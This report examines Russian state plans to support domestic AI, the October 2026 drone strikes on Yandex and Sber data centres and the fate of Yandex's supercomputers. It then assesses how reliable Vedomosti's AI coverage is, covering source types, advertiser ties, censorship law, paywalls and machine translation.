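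The plans that Vedomosti described in September were not final, as its sources had indicated, and they were still changing in November. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, reported that Shadaev told a CNews conference on November 12 that his ministry was working on a tax deduction for small and medium-sized businesses that buy services based on Russian models. The deduction would go to the client, while the subsidy in the September plan would go to the developer. The deduction may replace the subsidy or be added to it.

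State procurement could matter more than either scheme, since ministries and state companies are large customers. In August Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told the digital and finance ministries to study whether Russian AI should have priority in state purchases, with a report due by December 15, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper. On October 6 he said officials would adapt the procurement rules to create long-term demand for Russian AI, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

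### The drone attacks of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, Vedomosti reported that Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow, had stopped working after a drone attack and that some of the company's services were at risk of failing. The next day drones hit a second Yandex site, at Kaluga. Vedomosti reported failures in several services, and its news feed recorded a 2% fall in Yandex's share price. A strike on a third site, at Vladimir, followed within days.

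By October 14, three of Yandex's five data centres had fully or partly stopped working, according to BFM.ru's *Дроны вновь атаковали российскую IT-инфраструктуру* (2026). CNews described large-scale outages in Yandex's own services and across the Russian internet. Many other companies rent computers from Yandex, so a fire or power cut at one of its sites can take down websites with no visible connection to it. Yandex made its cloud services free until the end of the month.

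Overnight into October 14, drones attacked Sber's data centre at Balakovo, on the Volga, close to one of Russia's largest nuclear power stations. One person died, and homes were damaged. In the morning the regional governor, Roman Busargin, stressed that all infrastructure in the town was working normally. Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chairman, then confirmed that the data centre had been hit, Kommersant reported, and said that all the bank's services were running as usual.

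Vedyakhin's statement is plausible, because Sber keeps its main banking systems elsewhere and was building Balakovo as extra capacity. Yuzhny Federalny's *Атака БПЛА на ЦОД Сбербанка в Балакове грозит убытками в размере 25 млрд* (2026) does attribute temporary failures at the online shop Ozon, the email service Mail.ru and the social network VK to the strike on Balakovo, but the cause is hard to isolate after three hits on Yandex in a week.

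### What did Sber lose?

On October 15 Vedomosti published an article on how much damage the attack could have done to Sberbank. Yuzhny Federalny, a regional news site, drew on the paper's coverage that evening. It cites Vedomosti for the 0.45% fall in Sber's share price, to 285.85 rubles, and unnamed experts for the damage estimates. The experts put the cost of restoring the data centre site at 5–25 billion rubles and the loss of a single module, one of the centre's sections, at about 17 billion.

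The module figure seems to be an average price, which can be calculated without inspecting the damage. One estimate put the cost of all seven modules at 122 billion rubles, and a seventh of that is 17.4 billion. Another estimate put the whole site, a joint project with the state grid company Rosseti, at only 30 billion rubles, perhaps without the computers inside. The range of 5–25 billion runs from about a third of the average module price to almost one and a half times that price. Yuzhny Federalny put only the highest figure in its headline.

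According to the same account, about 80,000 servers could have been running at Balakovo. If so, even the higher cost estimate works out at about 1.5 million rubles, or $18,000, per server. Selectel's price for an AI server in Russia was at least $1 million, so nearly all of these machines must have been ordinary servers. The more serious loss for AI may be time, because Sber planned to install the country's most powerful supercomputer at Balakovo and start it in the first quarter of 2027. It is not known whether any of its accelerators were already in the building.

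Putin called an emergency meeting in the Kremlin after the attacks. Vedomosti reported that it was about improving information security, a term that may have included data backup but is an odd one for protection against drones. Putin's public comment was "They hit a few places." The digital and defence ministries also discussed how to protect data centres, and the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom proposed building "doomsday" data centres. Yuzhny Federalny mentions fears among companies that Yandex's data centres could come under temporary state management under presidential decree No. 604. Experts warned that moving data out of such sites in a hurry could lead to faulty security settings and leaks.

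### Yandex's three supercomputers

Yandex's supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and its third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. For more than two weeks the company did not say what had happened to them. On October 26 Vedomosti reported Yandex's statement that all three had survived and would move to new sites, where they would again run services and train AI.

Yandex's press office gave the statement to the Russian edition of Forbes, and no one outside the company has confirmed it. ServerNews adds that workers had already taken the machines out and were setting them up elsewhere. Shadaev said that Yandex had quickly switched its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more space. Yandex gave no date for resuming training, which requires a new site with a strong power supply, cooling and fast connections between all the chips.

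The three machines would have been very hard to replace. Yandex put them into service in 2020 and 2021, when it could still order directly from Nvidia. They contain about 3,800 A100 accelerators in some 470 servers. An H100 does roughly three times as much work as an A100, so about 150 newer servers could match them. At Selectel's price, those would cost at least $150 million. For a company of Yandex's size, supply might be a bigger obstacle than money. If Kodik's figures on parallel imports are even roughly right, replacing the machines would take more than a year's supply for the whole country.

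An American or Chinese company that lost a data centre could claim on its insurance and order new chips, though it might have to wait for them. A Russian company would have to compete for scarce imports or, like Sber, turn to Chinese suppliers. It could avoid the risk of drone strikes by renting computers abroad, but a model run outside Russia would not count as sovereign under the June draft and might lose its claim to state support.

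Together, the three machines reach about 50 petaflops, or 0.05 exaflops, on the Top500's test. That is two-thirds of Russia's total supercomputer power in 2022, according to the national strategy. The machines were in two buildings that drones could reach.

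## How far can a reader rely on Vedomosti's AI coverage?

Articles by Vedomosti's own reporters are a good guide to the AI plans, spending and requests of Russian companies and officials. The paper is weaker on AI abroad and on AI's dangers. Its site also carries a lot of text about AI that its reporters did not write, some of it from companies with something to sell. The law has made some subjects risky to report since 2022, so the lack of a report in Vedomosti is poor evidence that nothing happened.

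### Kinds of text

The web address usually shows what kind of text a page holds:

| Kind of text | Part of the address | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom report | /articles/, under a subject such as technology | What documents, officials or companies told the paper |
| Short news item | /news/ | That somebody made a statement, and when |
| Press release | /press_releases/ | What the issuer wants people to know |
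| Opinion column | /opinion/columns/ | The columnist's argument |
| Industry supplement | The supplement's own section, such as /legal/ | What people in that industry want |
| Partner material | /partner/ | The partner's experience and sales pitch |

Vedomosti has no separate web address for foreign news, which it publishes as articles or short items. The headlines often start with the name of the original outlet, such as "Bloomberg:" or "NYT:".

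In a typical newsroom report on August 28, 2026, Vedomosti described how AI developers want to resolve payment for the copyrighted work they train on. It added in the subheading that the IT industry opposed mandatory labelling of AI-generated content. The report is good evidence of the industry's position, but it doesn't establish whether labelling would work.

Two months earlier, on June 29, Vedomosti's law supplement had covered the other side of the payment dispute, that of media companies that wanted developers to pay for training data under contracts. Vedomosti's publisher is a media company and would presumably gain from such contracts, so the paper's coverage of this dispute calls for more caution than its coverage of server prices. The supplement's name appears at the top of the page, but the site's main newsline lists pieces from several supplements among the newsroom's articles,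 and a reader who clicks through from there can easily miss the difference.

Press releases are easier to spot. One from November 20 is headlined "Russia retains human control over AI", which is the issuer's claim, not the paper's finding. The page carrying another release, from June 30, linked to a text about Sber's annual shareholders' meeting. That text's address contains "erid", the identifier that Russian law requires on online advertising, so Sber is almost certainly an advertiser in a paper that covers it closely. The site's footer links to a page about Vedomosti and RFRIT, a state-backed fund that gives grants to Russian IT projects, so the publisher may also have dealings with the state's IT funding. Neither tie proves that anyone has influenced an article.

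Partner material looks most like journalism. Its section is called "Vedomosti&", which is almost identical to the paper's own name. Karanovich's October 6 text for Reksoft appeared there under the label "Interview", although it contains no interviewer's questions. Vedomosti printed, without outside confirmation, his statement that clients' engineers can set up a working environment in Reksoft's laboratory in under eight hours. His complaints about Chinese chips are more useful because other sources support them.

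### The American–Chinese chip contest

In the summer of 2026, Vedomosti covered the rivalry between the United States and China in three kinds of text. In the first, a short item on July 23, it reported that the United States might impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies if they were involved in "large-scale attacks". The item is enough to show that Washington had raised the possibility, but its opening sentence does not explain what kind of attacks it means. A company that hopes to buy Chinese chips needs those conditions more than it needs news of the threat.

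On August 6, Vedomosti published a column called "The race for hardware", which presented OpenAI, Anthropic and China as starting a fight for the AI chip market. Treating two American developers and a whole country as competitors is an interpretation, which is appropriate in a column.

The third text was an August 19 feature on how "a cold world war" in AI begins. Its headline is dramatic, but Vedomosti made the more modest claim that the two powers could split the world into two technological camps. Other Russian outlets reported facts that support this claim. On August 17, BFM.ru described two rival coalitions: Pax Silica, coordinated by the US State Department, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. On August 19, CNews reported that Washington intended to make cooperation on AI depend on a country's foreign policy.

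For events like these, the American or Chinese original is nearly always the better source, but readers in Russia may have trouble opening it. In June 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that it would restrict access to 81 media outlets from EU countries, according to *Censorship Chronicles*, a study by OONI, which measures internet blocking. A summary in Vedomosti may then be the easiest version to reach, but hard to check against the original.

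### AI safety and catastrophic risk

Vedomosti covers the dangers of AI, but thinly. It mentions smart weapons on its running topic page, "Artificial intelligence: for or against humans", and asks there whether an intelligent computer will obey the first law of robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being.

The individual pieces mostly concern work, markets and culture:

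- On July 22 Vedomosti interviewed a futurologist under the quotation "Unemployment and hunger are not the most pessimistic forecast".
- An August 13 column in Vedomosti, "A seat belt for AI", argued that "trusted" AI could become a new Russian speciality, which treats safety as a business opportunity.
- On August 31 Vedomosti quoted the phrase "AI could become the devil" in a headline. The speakers were from the media business, and their worry was that a draft law would make creative work worthless.
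- An October 12 column in Vedomosti asked why AI risks growing stupid along with humanity.

In the item closest to catastrophic risk, a short one from September 14, Vedomosti reported on a post in which Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the risks of AI real and warned of possible catastrophes. Lenta.ru's report on the same post, titled "On AI and the end of the world", included his view that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was hazy. The Vedomosti headline isn't wrong, but anyone who reads only the headline will think Medvedev was more alarmed than he was.

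Five days earlier, RIA Novosti had reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry for fear that the race between companies was bringing a "point of no return" closer. Russian-language reports of the resignation are easy to find, but none from Vedomosti turned up, though the paper may have run one. Even so, a reader who wants to follow the debate over whether people can keep control of advanced AI needs other sources.

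### Media law since 2022

Two days after the invasion of Ukraine, the media regulator Roskomnadzor threatened to block outlets and forbade them to use the words "war" and "invasion". *State control over information and media*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), recounts this and describes frequent self-censorship in Russian media. In August 2026, Vedomosti headlines still called the war the "special operation".

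Since March 2022, Russia has punished "knowingly false" information about the army under Article 207.3 of its criminal code. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that a Krasnoyarsk court jailed the freelance journalist Svetlana Khustik in September 2025 to await trial under this article, and that she faces up to ten years in prison. By then the authorities had labeled 341 journalists and outlets "foreign agents" and blocked more than 25,000 websites over war reporting. Working for a business daily does not protect journalists from detention, since CPJ's list of those detained in July 2025 includes one from Kommersant.

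None of this is about chips or language models, but a reporter who independently describes how drones reached a data centre, or the damage inside, takes a risk that a reporter quoting the governor does not. This may be why so much of what the public knows about the October attacks on Yandex and Sber comes from companies and officials.

Since December 2022 the authorities have been able to label anyone they consider to be under foreign influence a "foreign agent", even without foreign money, and Russian media must state the label whenever they mention its holder. Careful reporting does not prevent it. VTimes, a competitor founded by former Vedomosti editors, got the label even though, according to The Bell's *Independent media pressured as VTimes made 'foreign agent'*, it rarely covered politics or human rights and took a neutral line. A stricter status, "undesirable organization", makes it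 an offence to take part in an outlet's work or spread its material. Meduza has had that status since January 2023, so Vedomosti cannot safely quote it, although Meduza is free to quote Vedomosti.

Secrecy makes Vedomosti's chip coverage particularly hard to verify. Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed import figures in April 2022, so readers cannot check what dealers and cloud companies tell the paper against official data. Dealers also have good reason not to name their supply routes, since publicity could bring them American sanctions.

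### The label on Astra Linux

In the Reksoft text of October 6, Vedomosti reports Karanovich's remark about Chinese chips and Astra Linux with the words "considered a foreign agent in Russia" in brackets between "Astra" and "Linux". The label is strange because many state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run this operating system, and the authorities would be unlikely to let them use software from a foreign agent.

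Astra is also the name of an independent Russian news outlet that publishes mainly on Telegram, and the label most likely belongs to that outlet. The brackets interrupt a product name, which suggests that a program or a hurried editor searched for "Astra" and added the warning without reading on, though Vedomosti may have another explanation. The mistake doesn't affect what Karanovich says about chips. It does suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the page closely before it was published, and that editors would rather add an unnecessary label than risk a fine for omitting a required one.

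### Other outlets and later events

In June 2020, after the dispute over censorship, The Bell wrote that Vedomosti's editorial independence had ended. Journalists who share that view still use Vedomosti's reporting. Meduza's *Russian businesses boosted drone defense purchases sevenfold* (2026) is based on a Vedomosti article, even though Meduza had helped expose the paper's debts to Rosneft's bank. Kommersant, a direct rival, retold Vedomosti's October report on the request for 15 billion rubles for Russian chips the day it appeared.

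But an outlet that quotes Vedomosti hasn't necessarily checked its figures. The Meduza article, for example, repeats Vedomosti's report that companies' purchases of anti-drone equipment rose 6.6-fold in the first half of 2026, to 441.3 million rubles, according to the procurement tracker Tenderplan. It adds that a second platform, Kontur.Zakupok, "confirmed the trend", though that platform recorded a rise of 49%, to 25.71 million rubles, about a seventeenth of Tenderplan's total. Kontur.Zakupok counts only purchases through its own service, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show very different increases. Vedomosti's figures on state purchases of servers also come from Tenderplan and deserve the same caution.

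Kommersant can confirm a number or a date reported in Vedomosti, but it is likely to leave out the same things. Its reporters work under the same laws, and IntelliNews' *How do Russian journalists work in a time of war?* describes pressure on the paper from both the Kremlin and the EU. The EU cited what it called Kommersant's "manifestly pro-Kremlin stance" when it sanctioned the paper's owner, Alisher Usmanov.

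Later events are a better test of the coverage, and so far they mostly support it. On August 19 Vedomosti reported that servers had become more expensive in Russia, and in October cloud companies described the same increase and gave prices. Its October 8 report that Yandex's Sasovo site had stopped working also held up. The details of its September report on tax breaks were less reliable, since officials were still changing the terms in November. It is too early to judge the paper's reports about 2027 and 2030.

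### Free, metered and translated pages

Vedomosti sells subscriptions, and since autumn 2026 some of its pages have carried a tag in their code that shows the level of access. "Free" pages are open to everyone. "Metered" pages count towards the number a visitor can read before the site asks for a subscription. The tagging standard has a third value, "locked", for subscribers only.

The partner text from Reksoft, the item on Medvedev and the Vedomosti press release of November 20 were all free, while the October column on AI growing stupid was metered. Four pages are too few to prove a pattern, but if there is one, people who don't pay see more of what companies and officials want to tell them and less of the paper's own work. Non-subscribers can get much of what they miss on big stories from retellings by Lenta.ru, BFM.ru or Kommersant. For smaller stories they may have only the headline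 and the line below it, and the "devil" and Medvedev headlines show how misleading that can be.

Machine translation causes other losses. Russian headlines often leave out who is acting. One from August 6 reads, word for word, "to state buyers want to close loopholes for purchases of foreign electronics". A Russian reader notices that the headline does not name who wants this, but a program has to supply "they" or "the government". The verb in the August headline about Chinese systems, *mogut*, can mean "may" or "can", and "can reach the market in 2027" sounds much more certain than the report was. A translated page may also render "Vedomosti&" as plain "Vedomosti", and it will reproduce the foreign-agent label on Astra Linux as if it were a fact about the software. Meduza also uses an AI model for its English edition, but an editor reviews every draft. Readers using a browser's translator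 have to check the text themselves, and it is worth asking a Russian speaker about any figure or quotation that matters.
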